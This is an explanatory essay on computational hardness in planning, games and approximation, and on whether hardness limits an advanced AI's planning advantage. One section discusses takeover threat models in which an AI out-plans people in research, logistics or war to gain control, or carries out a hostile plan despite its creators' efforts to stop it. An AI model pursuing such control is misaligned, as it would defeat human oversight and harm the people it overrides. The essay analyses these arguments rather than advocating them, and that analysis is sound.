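# Computational hardness and the returns to extra thinking in planning

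## The argument from computational hardness and the ideas it needs

A problem is computationally hard when the work of solving it grows so steeply with its size that even very fast computers cannot solve large cases in a practical amount of time. Many problems of planning, strategy and design seem to be hard, and some writers infer that an AI far more intelligent than people would plan only slightly better than people do. Others reply that real problems are seldom the hardest ones, that a good plan usually works nearly as well as the best one, and that a small advantage can decide a contest.

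The usual example is the travelling salesman problem, such as finding the shortest route for a delivery van that leaves a depot, visits a number of stops and returns. With 10 stops there are 10 choices for the first, 9 for the second and so on, which makes 3,628,800 possible orders. Twenty stops allow about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, and 30 stops about 2.7 × 10³². A computer that measured a billion routes a second would need four thousandths of a second to check every order for 10 stops, 77 years for 20, and some 600,000 times the present age of the universe for 30.

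A problem can have a huge number of possible solutions and still be easy. The forum post *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* rightly lists alphabetizing 200 books among the easy tasks, even though the books can be shelved in an enormous number of orders. Comparing two titles shows which goes first, whatever the other 198 are. Finding the shortest tour is harder because the best next stop depends on all the other stops, so it can't be found by comparing two stops alone.

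In 1962 Michael Held and Richard Karp published a faster method that avoids listing every tour. For each set of stops, and each possible last stop in the set, it stores only the shortest route that covers the set and ends at that stop. A list of n stops has 2ⁿ such sets, and the method takes roughly n² × 2ⁿ steps. At a billion steps a second, that takes about a quarter of an hour for 30 stops and about 130,000 years for 60.

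### Easy, hard and hardest

A particular list of stops is an *instance* of the tour problem, and n is its size. The *running time* of a method is the number of elementary steps it takes, as a function of n. Computer scientists count steps rather than seconds because the number of seconds depends on the machine, and they care most about how quickly the number of steps grows with n. They consider a method fast if its running time grows as a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, but not if it grows as 2ⁿ.

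*P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that some method solves in time that grows as a power of n. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems whose proposed solutions can be checked that fast. "Is there a tour under 100 kilometres?" belongs to NP, since anyone given such a tour can add up the distances. Adding up the distances doesn't show that a tour is the *shortest*, because a shorter one might exist. Everything in P is also in NP, and the P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same. Scientific American's *Searching for Easy Answers to Hard Computational Questions* illustrates the difference with a jigsaw puzzle, where solving one and recognizing a solved one are separate skills.

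Problems that look alike can differ in how hard they are to solve. A lecturer at the Santa Fe Institute compares two questions about networks, which can be pictured as street maps. The first is whether a walker can use every street exactly once, which can be settled by counting the streets that meet at each junction. The second is whether a walker can visit every junction exactly once, and nobody knows a test for this that is quick on every map.

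If the walk must end where it started, the junction question can be translated into a question about delivery tours. The translation uses a table of distances in which two junctions are 1 kilometre apart if a street joins them and 2 kilometres apart if none does. With 30 junctions, the walk exists exactly when there is a tour of 30 kilometres, so a fast method for delivery tours could also be used to answer the junction question. Such a translation is called a *reduction*. A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP can be quickly translated into it, which makes it at least as hard as all of them.

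In the Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. That problem, the tour problem and tens of thousands of others reduce to each other, so a fast method for any one would give fast methods for all.

Most experts think there is no such method, though they have no proof. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that P and NP differ at 96 per cent. He had earlier lowered it from 97 to 95 after Anthropic and OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a certain NP-hard problem in logic needs time growing exponentially with the number of variables. He then raised it by a point because the same two companies had just proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The refutation matters here because writers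 on AI often treat "NP-hard" and "exponential" as synonyms, but a running time can outgrow every power of n and still stay far below 2ⁿ.

NP-hardness theorems concern the *worst case*, the hardest instance of each size. If P and NP differ, no method solves every instance of the tour problem in time that grows as a power of n. Many instances may still be easy. For example, if all 30 stops lie on one circular road with no short cuts across it, the driver can simply follow the road. For the rest, people and computers use *heuristics*, methods that usually find good solutions but don't guarantee them. "Drive to the nearest stop not yet visited" is a heuristic for tours. For scheduling a meeting, the forum post recommends starting with the person who is hardest to schedule and backtracking when no workable time is left.

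How much computational hardness limits a more powerful planner depends on how fast the required computation grows with the size of the problem. The table shows how large an instance a planner who can barely solve one with 100 items could solve using the same method and more computing power.

| Work grows as | Twice the power | A thousand times | A million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 200 items (twice the size) | 100,000 | 100 million |
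| n³ | 126 items (about 26% more) | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 2ⁿ | 101 items (one more) | 110 | 120 |

The intuition behind the whole argument about AI comes from the bottom row, where a million times the computing power lets the planner handle only 20 more items. Growth rates between those in the last two rows allow much larger gains. If the work grew as 2 to the power of √n, for example, doubling the computing power would take the planner from 100 items to 121, and a millionfold increase would take it to about 900.

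### From hard problems to a limit on AI

The fullest statement of the argument comes from an opponent. The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, reconstructed it step by step in order to reject it. In slightly plainer words, the premises are these:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are computationally hard. (The examples include delivery tours, proving theorems, training neural networks, playing Go and planning with incomplete information. Some of these belong to classes such as PSPACE that may be harder than NP.)
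2. Any agent can solve a hard task only when the instance is small.
3. The best agent therefore solves only slightly larger instances than the others.
4. Solving a slightly larger instance brings only a slightly greater reward.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

An AI would then have only a small effect on the world by becoming the best agent in it. The argument extends this conclusion to all AIs together, on the grounds that if each has small effects, the total is small too. Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but disputes the premises.

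The argument bears on whether AI could gain decisive power because many accounts of how that might happen rely on better planning. In these accounts, an AI out-thinks its opponents in research, logistics, negotiation or war, and uses its lead to gain control. If the argument's premises hold, the AI's plans would be only slightly better than those of a competent human staff, and it would need some other advantage to take power. If any premise fails, the argument no longer provides this reassurance, though other obstacles might still stop an AI from taking power.

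Writers who make this kind of argument have had different targets, and most of them rely on only part of the chain. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the science-fiction novelist Ramez Naam argued against a "hard takeoff", in which AIs design ever better AIs so fast that a godlike intelligence appears almost at once. He replied that "most real-world problems don't scale linearly", and took his evidence from chemistry. Computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times since the 1950s, yet modelling molecules exactly is still out of reach beyond a few electrons, and even the fastest and crudest approximations need work that grows as n². He then applied the same idea to designing intelligence, using a small growth model in which each generation of AI is a smaller improvement on the last.

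Naam's essay first appeared in early 2014 as a guest post on the novelist Charlie Stross's blog. Hertling (2014) soon wrote a friendly rebuttal, *the singularity is still closer than it appears*. Hertling thought the matter depended on a series of probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

In *The Myth of The Innovation Menace* (2018), Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's first chief technology officer, used the history of mathematics to make an argument mainly about jobs. Even a smart watch can add numbers billions of times faster than a person, yet NASA employs far more programmers and mathematicians than it employed human "computers" in the 1960s. He explained that each gain in computing power brings a new class of problems within reach, and somebody has to work out how to solve them. Theorists have also shown that some problems will always be challenging or even impossible for computers, so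 he saw no end date for human work at the limits of what computers can do. He described intelligence, like mathematics, as "a huge constellation of tasks of widely differing complexity", and predicted that AI will take over more and more of these tasks while others remain too hard for it for some time.

In the same lecture, Myhrvold said it was absurd to think that AI could be a greater danger than nuclear weapons. He thought the idea required four unfounded assumptions, the last being that an AI could acquire the means to carry out a hostile plan despite its creators' best efforts to stop it. He did not base this dismissal on computational hardness, although a limit on planning would bear directly on the last assumption. His view had not softened by 2025, when he compared fear of AI overlords to fear of Sauron, the villain of *The Lord of the Rings*, according to The Letter Two's *Microsoft's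 First CTO Says AI Is 'Three to Five Miracles' Away* (2025).

Computer scientists have also made versions of the case. In January 2018, Edward Felten considered on the Princeton CITP blog whether machines that design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion. He wrote that whether such design work has diminishing returns is "a question in computational complexity theory", and he found it very plausible that it does. Boaz Barak and Benjamin Edelman later made a related case about long-range planning in an unpredictable world.

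Keith Adams makes the boldest recent version of the argument in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (Adams, 2026). Adams, who was at Facebook's AI laboratory when it started, objects that nobody can prove theorems about "intelligence", whereas hardness has an exact meaning and limits any solver "no matter how smart". He argues that intractable problems would limit an artificial superintelligence much as they limit people. He also suggests that anyone who wants barriers around AI should build them from hard problems, as cryptographers do. He uses these points to argue against calls to halt AI research.

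*Many Common Problems are NP-Hard* makes the milder argument that hardness limits the quality of solutions. Its author finds hard problems throughout daily life, such as seating wedding guests, packing a suitcase and timetabling exams, and grants that heuristics quickly give decent answers to them. But past a certain point, each further improvement takes far more work than the one before. The author sees the same pattern in AI models that reason before they answer, whose results improve steadily only when the computation spent on thinking keeps doubling. Such *logarithmic returns*, a roughly fixed gain for each doubling of effort, can limit a planner even if the problems it faces never get larger. When readers pointed to Gwern's objections, the author mostly agreed with them and settled for calling complexity a "soft limit" in some circumstances.

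### What theorems can settle

Mathematicians can prove that a task is NP-hard once somebody has written it as a formal problem. Only observation can show whether the formal problem captures the real task, and whether most tasks are hard. For example, choosing the most valuable set of items to pack under a weight limit is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. A commenter on the forum post objected that travellers don't solve this problem when they pack. They make more space, leave something behind or buy another bag. The author replied that such tasks mix hard computation with subjective judgement, which seems fair, but no theorem shows how much of each they involve.

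If P and NP differ, a theorem supports the claim that hard tasks can be solved only when they are small. The theorem doesn't specify how small. Solvers might start to fail at 30 stops or at 30 million, and only running them on real instances can show where. *10 quick takes about AGI*, another forum post, adds that a solver may exploit a regularity in the instance at hand, accept an approximation, use randomness or find a way to avoid the problem altogether. It concludes that complexity theory has nothing practical to say about the limits of AI, whereas Adams considers the theory the most secure basis for argument in the debate. Both accept the mathematics but disagree about how often an agent faces something like the worst case and needs an exact answer.

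Hardness theorems don't compare one solver with another, so they can't show on their own that the best agent will be only slightly ahead. Gwern quotes Aaronson's observation that the P versus NP question "says nothing about the differences, or lack thereof, between humans and machines". Theorists deliberately ignore constant factors, so a method that runs a million times faster on one machine than on another counts as the same method. Arithmetic like that in the table provides part of the comparison if both solvers use the same method and differ only in computing power. Measurement is needed to determine which row fits a given task, how far apart people and machines are, and whether the stronger solver also has better methods.

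The theory of computation does not cover the rewards of a better plan, which depend on who else is competing and how the prize is divided. A delivery firm that shortens its routes by 1 per cent saves about 1 per cent of its fuel. If the firm is bidding for a contract that goes entirely to the lowest bidder, the same saving may win it the whole contract, or gain it nothing if a rival still bids less.

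It is similarly difficult to predict what a small advantage will amount to over time. A 1 per cent advantage becomes a factor of 2.7 if it compounds a hundred times, but stays at 1 per cent if rivals copy it each time. A mathematical model can describe either case, but finding out which one happens takes evidence. Extending a conclusion about one AI to all AIs also takes evidence, about what a very large number of copies could do together even if each planned no better than a person.

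## Theorems on finding optimal plans and strategies

Theorems about planning give the firmest support for the first premise in Gwern's reconstruction, that most tasks facing an intelligent agent are computationally hard. Since 1971, theorists have formalized many kinds of planning, and most of the general problems turned out to be at least NP-hard. Some are probably harder than anything in NP, and a few have no fast algorithm even if P equals NP.

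Theorists rank a problem's difficulty by looking for a class in which it is *complete*. This means that the problem belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it, so no problem in the class is harder.

### Turning a plan into a formula

*Satisfiability* is the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can each be set to true or false so that the formula is true. It was the first problem proved NP-complete. Stephen Cook in 1971, and Leonid Levin independently in 1973, proved that every problem in NP reduces to it.

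For any problem in NP, Cook's formula describes a run of the program that checks proposed solutions, with a variable for the content of each memory cell at each step. The formula requires the run to start from the given instance, follow the program's rules at each step, and end in "yes". It doesn't specify the proposed solution, so it can be satisfied exactly when some solution would pass the check. Because the checking program is fast, the formula isn't much longer than the instance.

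The same translation works for plans, and Henry Kautz and Bart Selman turned it into a practical planning method in 1992. Suppose a courier must open a locked storeroom, and the key hangs by the entrance. In each step the courier can take the key or open the door, and opening the door requires the key. Can the door be open after two steps? The formula needs ten variables:

- K0, K1 and K2 are true if the courier has the key at the start, after step 1 and after step 2.
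- D0, D1 and D2 are true if the door is open at those times.
- T1 and T2 are true if the courier takes the key in step 1 or step 2.
- U1 and U2 are true if the courier opens the door in step 1 or step 2.

The formula joins these conditions with "and":

1. At the start there is no key in hand and the door is shut: not K0, and not D0.
2. At the end the door is open: D2.
3. Opening requires the key: U1 implies K0, and U2 implies K1.
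4. Actions have their effects: T1 implies K1, and U1 implies D1, and likewise for step 2.
5. Nothing changes without a cause: K1 implies K0 or T1, and D1 implies D0 or U1, and likewise for step 2. A key in hand stays in hand, and an open door stays open.
6. The courier does one thing at a time: not both T1 and U1, and not both T2 and U2.

A solver can reason backwards from D2. Either the door was already open after step 1 or the courier opened it in step 2. It can't have been open after step 1, because that would require U1, which implies K0, and K0 is false. So U2 is true, which makes K1 true, which makes T1 true. The satisfying values give the plan, which is to take the key and then open the door. The formula for a one-step plan has no satisfying values, so two steps is the minimum.

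With f facts, a actions and a limit of t steps, the formula has f(t + 1) + a·t variables. If the limit grows no faster than a power of the problem's size, deciding whether a plan exists within it is NP-complete.

### Plans too long to write down

Without such a limit, the shortest plan can be exponentially long. Suppose a planner starts with a row of n switches, all off, and must reach the state where all are on. A switch can be turned on only when every switch to its right is on, and turning it on switches all of those off again. Only one move is legal at each point, and the row counts up in binary, so thirty switches take 1,073,741,823 moves.

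STRIPS is a standard planning language in which a problem consists of true-or-false facts and actions with preconditions and effects. In 1994 Tom Bylander proved that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has a plan, of any length, is PSPACE-complete, even if no action has more than two preconditions and two effects. *PSPACE* is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a power of the problem's size, with no limit on time. It contains all of NP, since a computer can test proposed solutions one after another in the same memory.

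The proof has two parts. The first shows that planning belongs to PSPACE. To check whether a planner can get from state A to state B in at most 2ᵏ steps, a computer tries every possible midpoint M and tests whether the planner can get from A to M, and from M to B, in half as many steps each. It keeps halving until it reaches single steps. It stores one midpoint per level at a time, so n facts need only about n² bits, although the search may take longer than the age of the universe. The second part shows that planning is as hard as anything in PSPACE. Bylander let the facts describe a computer's memory and the actions describe its elementary steps, so that a plan exists exactly when the computation ends in "yes".

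### Missing information and separate teammates

STRIPS planners know the state of the world and the effect of every action. In 1987, Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis studied planning without that certainty. In their model, a *Markov decision process*, each action leads from one state to another with known probabilities and costs. If the agent always sees the current state, finding the best policy is in P. If it can't tell some states apart, deciding whether some policy has an expected cost of zero over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete. This holds even though the input lists every state, whereas a STRIPS problem uses n facts to describe 2ⁿ states.

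Their proof starts from a game in which an agent tries to make every clause of a logical formula true. The agent sets some of the variables, and chance sets the others in between. At the start, chance also secretly picks one clause, and the agent is penalized if that clause ends up false. Any clause might be the secret one, so the expected penalty is zero only if the agent's policy always makes every clause true. The process tracks only the secret clause, so it needs few states. With no limit on the number of steps, the problem can become undecidable. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that no program can tell in every case whether some policy reaches a goal with more than a given probability.

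Planning is harder still when two or more agents share a goal but each sees only its own observations. Daniel Bernstein, Robert Givan, Neil Immerman and Shlomo Zilberstein (2002) proved that deciding whether such agents have policies that together earn at least a given expected reward in a limited number of steps is NEXP-complete. *NEXP* is the exponential counterpart of NP, in which proposed solutions may be exponentially long and may take exponential time to check.

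Suppose a floor of 2ᵏ by 2ᵏ squares must be covered with tiles, under rules about which tiles may lie next to each other. Each of two agents is given one square and must say which tile belongs there. The two squares are either the same or neighbours. Neither agent knows which square the other was given, so they can guarantee compatible answers only by agreeing beforehand on a valid tiling of the whole floor. Identifying a square takes only 2k bits, so a short team problem can represent an exponentially large puzzle.

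If the two agents could instantly share everything they saw, they would act as a single agent, and the problem would drop back to PSPACE. This gives some reason to expect that copies of an AI that share information freely would coordinate better than a human staff whose members each know different things. But this compares worst cases, and the single-agent problem is already very hard.

### Strategy against opponents

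*EXPTIME* is the class of yes-or-no problems solvable in time 2 to the power of some polynomial in the size of the input. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that chess on an n × n board is EXPTIME-complete. The problem is to decide whether White can force a win from a given position, where each side has one king and the number of other pieces grows with the board. John Michael Robson proved the same for Go in 1983, under the basic ko rule, which forbids a player from immediately retaking a single stone.

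A computer can solve either game in exponential time by listing all positions and working backwards from the finished ones. The hardness half of the proof uses positions that simulate a different game, in which two players take turns changing the values of variables, each trying to make a formula true. Larry Stockmeyer and Ashok Chandra had already proved that game EXPTIME-complete. The result depends on allowing very long games, so Fraenkel and Lichtenstein left out the rule that allows a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. If the rules capped the length of a game at some power of n, a computer could search one line of play at a time, and the problem would be in PSPACE.

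Some contests are much easier to solve. In a two-player *zero-sum* game, one side's gain is the other's loss, and a payoff table can list the result of every pair of choices. Suppose an attacker chooses between two depots, worth 3 and 1, and the defender can guard only one of them. An attack on a guarded depot gains nothing. If the defender guards the richer depot with probability p, attacking it gains 3(1 − p) on average, and attacking the other gains p. The defender chooses p to make v as small as possible while keeping both gains at most v. The solution is p = 3/4 and v = 3/4. Both depots then give the attacker the same average gain, so knowing the odds doesn't help.

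Minimizing a quantity under such inequalities is *linear programming*, which Leonid Khachiyan proved to be in P in 1979. A larger payoff table adds inequalities and unknowns, so the running time grows as a power of the table's size. In chess, however, each row would be a complete strategy, with a reply prepared for every position, so the table would be too large for anyone to write down.

Many conflicts are not zero-sum. For instance, two firms in a price war can both lose. The usual solution for such games is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium if the players can randomize, so the hard part is finding one.

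Papadimitriou defined the class *PPAD* in 1994 for searches of this kind. The problem can be described as a network of one-way streets in which each junction has at most one street leading in and one leading out, so the network consists of separate paths and loops. Given a junction where a path starts, the task is to find another path end, which must exist. A short program gives the neighbours of any junction, but there are exponentially many junctions, and following the path may take exponentially long.

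Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete for three or more players. They allowed a tiny error because the exact probabilities can be irrational. Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng proved it for two players. The proofs combine small games that each perform a calculation. In one, a player's probability of making a certain move has to equal the sum of two other players' probabilities. The end of a path can be read from the equilibria of the combined game. Finding a *good* equilibrium is even harder, and Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel had shown in 1989 that deciding whether some equilibrium gives a player at least a certain payoff is NP-hard.

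These results don't restrict an agent that can predict how its rivals will play, because it doesn't need to find an equilibrium. It can quickly compute the average payoff of each row of the table, weighted by how likely the rivals' choices are, and pick the best row. When no agent can predict the others, the hardness applies to all of them.

### Proofs and assumptions

The theorems place each problem in a class, but most of them rule out a fast method only on some further assumption.

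| Task | Complete for | Assumption needed to rule out a fast method |
|---|---|---|
| Plan within a limited number of steps | NP | P ≠ NP |
| Plan of any length; decisions with partial observation and a limited horizon | PSPACE | P ≠ PSPACE, which follows from P ≠ NP |
| Nash equilibrium from a two-player payoff table | PPAD | PPAD problems have no fast method, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP |
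| Forced win in n × n chess or Go | EXPTIME | None |
| Joint policy for agents with separate information | NEXP | None |

The last two rows need no assumption because of a theorem that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. The proof uses *diagonalization*, which builds something that differs from every candidate. A program D takes another program's text as input, runs that program on its own text for up to 2ⁿ steps, where n is the length of the text, and gives the opposite answer. D answers a yes-or-no question in roughly exponential time. If a fast program F answered the same question, then with enough padding in its text F would finish within 2ⁿ steps, and D would give the opposite of F's answer on that text. So no such F exists, and some problems in EXPTIME lie outside P. Every problem in EXPTIME reduces to n × n chess, so n × n chess also lies outside P.

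Nobody has done the same for NP, and the P versus NP question was still open on 3 December 2026. The nearest result came on 23 November 2026, when Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant proposed in the 1970s. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day.

The result concerns two ways of reducing a square table of numbers to one number, the *determinant* and the *permanent*. Gil (2026) computes both in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* for the table with rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9. The determinant is 1 × (5×9 − 6×8) − 2 × (4×9 − 6×7) + 3 × (4×8 − 5×7), which is 0. The permanent is the same formula with every minus sign changed to a plus, which gives 450. If a table has a 1 wherever a worker can do a job and a 0 elsewhere, its permanent is the number of ways to give every job to a different worker. For large tables, both formulas have far too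 many terms to add up one by one. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that takes about n³ steps for an n × n table, but nobody knows a comparable one for the permanent.

*VP* contains the families of polynomials whose degree, and the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute them, grow no faster than a fixed power of n. *VNP* contains sums of exponentially many values of such polynomials, and the permanent is complete for it. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that Anthropic proved that the permanent of an n × n table needs at least 2 to the power of c(log n)^(4/3) operations, for some constant c. This bound eventually exceeds every fixed power of n, but very slowly. If c were 1, with logarithms to base 2, it would equal n² for n = 256 and n³ for n = 134 million. According to Aaronson, OpenAI's bound has the exponent 5/4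 instead of 4/3, and the best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations.

Both proofs end in a diagonalization, but neither settles P versus NP, because ordinary programs can read individual digits and branch on them as well as add and multiply. Fortnow gives an example of how much weaker algebra can be. Deciding whether a logical formula is ever true is NP-complete, while deciding whether an algebraic circuit ever gives a non-zero result is easy, since random inputs will almost certainly produce one if any inputs do. Gil concludes that P could equal NP only if bit operations somehow made permanents easy to compute. That goes too far, because computing a permanent is a counting problem. Counting solutions can be harder than finding one, and nobody has shown that P = NP would make exact counting easy.

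Experts disagree about how close P versus NP is to being resolved. Fortnow doesn't expect a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine", and compares using language models on the problem to many cavemen working together to reach the moon. A reader replied that AI may soon do centuries' worth of mathematics in months. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that for the first time he felt a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far". OpenAI had just proved that about n^(9/4) steps are necessary and sufficient to multiply n × n matrices, and he had never expected such a lower bound to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP.

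Most participants in the argument about AI already assume that P ≠ NP, so proving it would change little. A proof that P = NP could change the argument a great deal, but only if it came with a usable method. Basu and Sabin (2026) note in *AI's assault on the impossible* that such a proof might not provide one.

### From theorems to actual plans

These theorems all concern methods that give the exact answer on every instance of every size. A hard problem can become easy when the answer doesn't have to be exact. Naresh Gupta and Dana Nau proved in 1992 that finding the shortest way to rearrange stacks of blocks is NP-hard. But it is easy to find a decent plan by putting all the blocks on the table and then building the new stacks, which moves no block more than twice.

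The instances that make a problem hard may also never come up in practice. The chess positions in Fraenkel and Lichtenstein's proof have pieces arranged to work like a logical circuit, and no real game would produce them.

Another gap between the theorems and practice is that the EXPTIME theorem for chess applies only as boards grow, while ordinary chess has one board and a finite number of positions. A big enough table of best moves would therefore solve ordinary chess in a fixed number of steps. Nobody can build that table, but the theorem isn't the reason. Robson proved in 1984 that draughts, or checkers, is also EXPTIME-complete on n × n boards, yet in 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues solved it on the ordinary 8 × 8 board, which has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, and showed that perfect play leads to a draw. Chess and Go remain unsolved, but programs play both far above human level without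 playing perfectly.

Theorems about how running time grows with problem size can also make problems look easier than they are in practice. OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with an algorithm that decides formulas with n variables in time that grows more slowly than 2 to the power of any fixed fraction of n. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger formula. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, Computational Complexity, 2026) points out that the algorithm also gives no new result for delivery tours, because translating a tour problem into a formula adds too many variables.

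In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that the new algorithm will never beat the solvers people already use for such formulas. He adds that he is running out of real-world problems, apart from breaking codes, that would still require P = NP.

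## Theorems on near-optimal solutions

The easy way to restack blocks produces a plan at most twice as long as the shortest one if the planner leaves alone every block that is already in its final place with the right blocks beneath it. Every other block has to move at least once in any plan, and the easy plan moves it at most twice. The method therefore has an *approximation ratio* of 2. This ratio is the guaranteed quality of a method's solution divided by the quality of the best possible one. It is above 1 when the aim is to minimize something, such as the length of a tour, and below 1 when the aim is to maximize something, such as the value of the items in a suitcase.

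NP-hard problems differ enormously in how closely a fast method can approach the best solution.

### From any accuracy to a fixed ratio

The knapsack problem is among the easiest hard problems to approximate. If the items have small whole-number values, a computer can solve it exactly with a table that stores, for each total value, the lightest set of items worth that much. The table becomes too large when the values have many digits. In 1975 Oscar Ibarra and Chul Kim avoided this by rounding the values. Let n be the number of items and V the value of the most valuable one that fits, and round every value down to a multiple of εV/n. Each item loses less than εV/n, so a packing loses less than εV, and the best packing is worth at least V. The result is within a fraction ε of the best after about n³/ε steps, so halving the error doubles the number of steps. For 100 items and an error of 1 per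 cent, that is 100 million steps, or a tenth of a second at a billion steps a second.

Delivery tours on a flat map can also be brought within any chosen percentage of the shortest length, but this takes more computation. Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell independently found methods for doing so in 1996. Arora's method divides the map into smaller and smaller squares and lets the tour cross each boundary only at a few fixed points. If the grid is placed at random, the detours to these points add little length on average. The method then uses a table like Held and Karp's to find the best tour that crosses only at those points.

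A 2021 version by Sándor Kisfaludi-Bak, Jesper Nederlof and Karol Węgrzycki takes about n log n × 2^(c/ε) steps, for some constant c. Halving the error ε squares the last factor, so each doubling of the number of steps adds only a fixed amount to 1/ε. They also showed that no method could do much better under a strengthened Exponential Time Hypothesis, but that hypothesis was refuted along with the original. As Computational Complexity points out, a lower bound may still be true when the assumption used to prove it is false.

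Travel times and road distances rarely fit on a flat map, but they usually obey one rule, which is that a detour through a third stop is never shorter than the direct trip. For such *metric* tours, Nicos Christofides found a method with a ratio of 3/2 in 1976:

1. Join all the stops by the shortest possible network of roads. This network is shorter than the best tour, because removing one leg from a tour leaves a network that joins all the stops.
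2. Pair up the stops where an odd number of roads meet, using the cheapest set of extra roads. A tour of just those stops splits into two such pairings, so the cheaper one costs at most half the best tour.
3. An even number of roads now meets at every stop, so the driver can use each road exactly once and skip any stop already visited.

Nobody improved on this ratio for more than forty years, until Anna Karlin, Nathan Klein and Shayan Oveis Gharan lowered it by about 10⁻³⁶ in 2020. Hardness proofs rule out only guarantees within about 1 per cent of the shortest tour, so a much better method may exist.

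*Max-Cut* is the problem of dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible running between them. For example, a manager might want to split the staff into two shifts that separate as many quarrelling pairs as possible. Assigning each person to a shift by coin toss separates half of these pairs on average.

In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson raised the guarantee to 0.878. Their method gives each person an arrow of length 1 in a many-dimensional space and arranges the arrows to maximize the total of (1 − cos θ)/2 over all quarrelling pairs, where θ is the angle between the two arrows. This is a *semidefinite program*, a relative of linear programming that computers can solve quickly. Its maximum is at least the number of quarrelling pairs that the best real split separates, because any real split corresponds to arrows pointing in one of two opposite directions.

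A random plane through the centre then divides the arrows into two shifts and separates each pair with probability θ/π, where θ is the angle between the two arrows. The ratio of θ/π to (1 − cos θ)/2 is lowest at about 134 degrees, where it is 0.878.

### How the PCP theorem creates a gap

To prove that a good approximation is NP-hard, theorists need instances whose best solutions are either excellent or clearly worse, with nothing in between. Tours with arbitrary distances give a simple example. The translation in the first section put 1 kilometre between junctions joined by a street and 2 kilometres between the rest. If we change the 2 to a million, thirty junctions have a tour of 30 kilometres when a walk through all of them exists, and otherwise every tour is longer than a million kilometres. A method with a ratio of 30,000 would therefore determine whether such a walk exists, and larger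 distances rule out larger ratios.

Most problems have no number that can be inflated like this, and Cook's formula has no gap. Even when no solution passes the check, an assignment can describe a run of the checking program in which a single step breaks the rules. That assignment violates one clause among perhaps millions, so satisfying nearly all the clauses doesn't show that a solution exists.

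The *PCP theorem*, which Arora and colleagues proved in 1992, supplies the missing gap. It gives a fast way to translate any formula into a new one. If the original formula is satisfiable, so is the new one. If the original is unsatisfiable, every assignment violates at least a fixed fraction of the new clauses, however long the formula is. PCP stands for "probabilistically checkable proof", because an assignment that satisfies the new formula proves that the original is satisfiable, and a reader can check this proof by testing random clauses. If the fraction is 1 per cent, a reader who tests 500 random clauses will catch a false proof more than 99 times in 100.

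Irit Dinur gave a simpler proof in 2005 that builds the gap in rounds. At the start, as few as one of the m constraints may be violated. Each round links the constraints into a well-connected network and replaces each variable with a list of claimed values for all the variables near it. Each new constraint compares two lists and checks the old constraints inside them, so one violated old constraint leads to many violated new ones. The violated fraction at least doubles each round, while the instance grows by only a constant factor. After about log₂ m rounds, the fraction is a constant and the instance has grown only polynomially.

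Suppose it is NP-hard to tell satisfiable formulas from those in which no assignment satisfies more than 99 per cent of the clauses. A method that always satisfied more than 99 per cent of the maximum possible number of clauses would tell them apart, because it would satisfy more than 99 per cent of all the clauses exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

Theorists usually start from a stronger version called *label cover*. Each junction of a network gets a label from a fixed list, and each link has a rule about which pairs of labels it allows. Fei, Minzer and Wang (2026) explain in *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* that the PCP theorem and a theorem about asking many questions at once together make the gap arbitrarily wide. For any ε > 0, if the list of labels is long enough, it is NP-hard to tell networks in which all the rules can hold at once from those in which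 at most a fraction ε of the rules can.

### Where simple methods are the best possible

If each clause of a formula joins three different variables, or their negations, with "or", then each clause is false for only one of the eight settings of its variables. Setting each variable by a coin toss therefore satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, and so satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average.

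A computer can satisfy at least 7/8 of the clauses without relying on luck. It sets the variables one at a time. For each variable, it works out the average score that coin tosses for the remaining variables would give after "true" and after "false", then picks the value with the higher average. The average before each choice is the mean of those two averages, so the higher one is at least as good, and the average never falls below its starting value of 7/8.

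Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that guaranteeing more than 7/8 is NP-hard. His proof uses equations such as "x + y + z is odd", where each variable is 0 or 1. He encoded each label of a label-cover problem as a long table of bits and tested the tables by reading three bits at a time, so that each test was one equation. He showed that, for any small ε, it is NP-hard to tell systems in which a fraction 1 − ε of the equations can hold from those in which at most 1/2 + ε can, which is only ε more than the fraction that random values satisfy on average.

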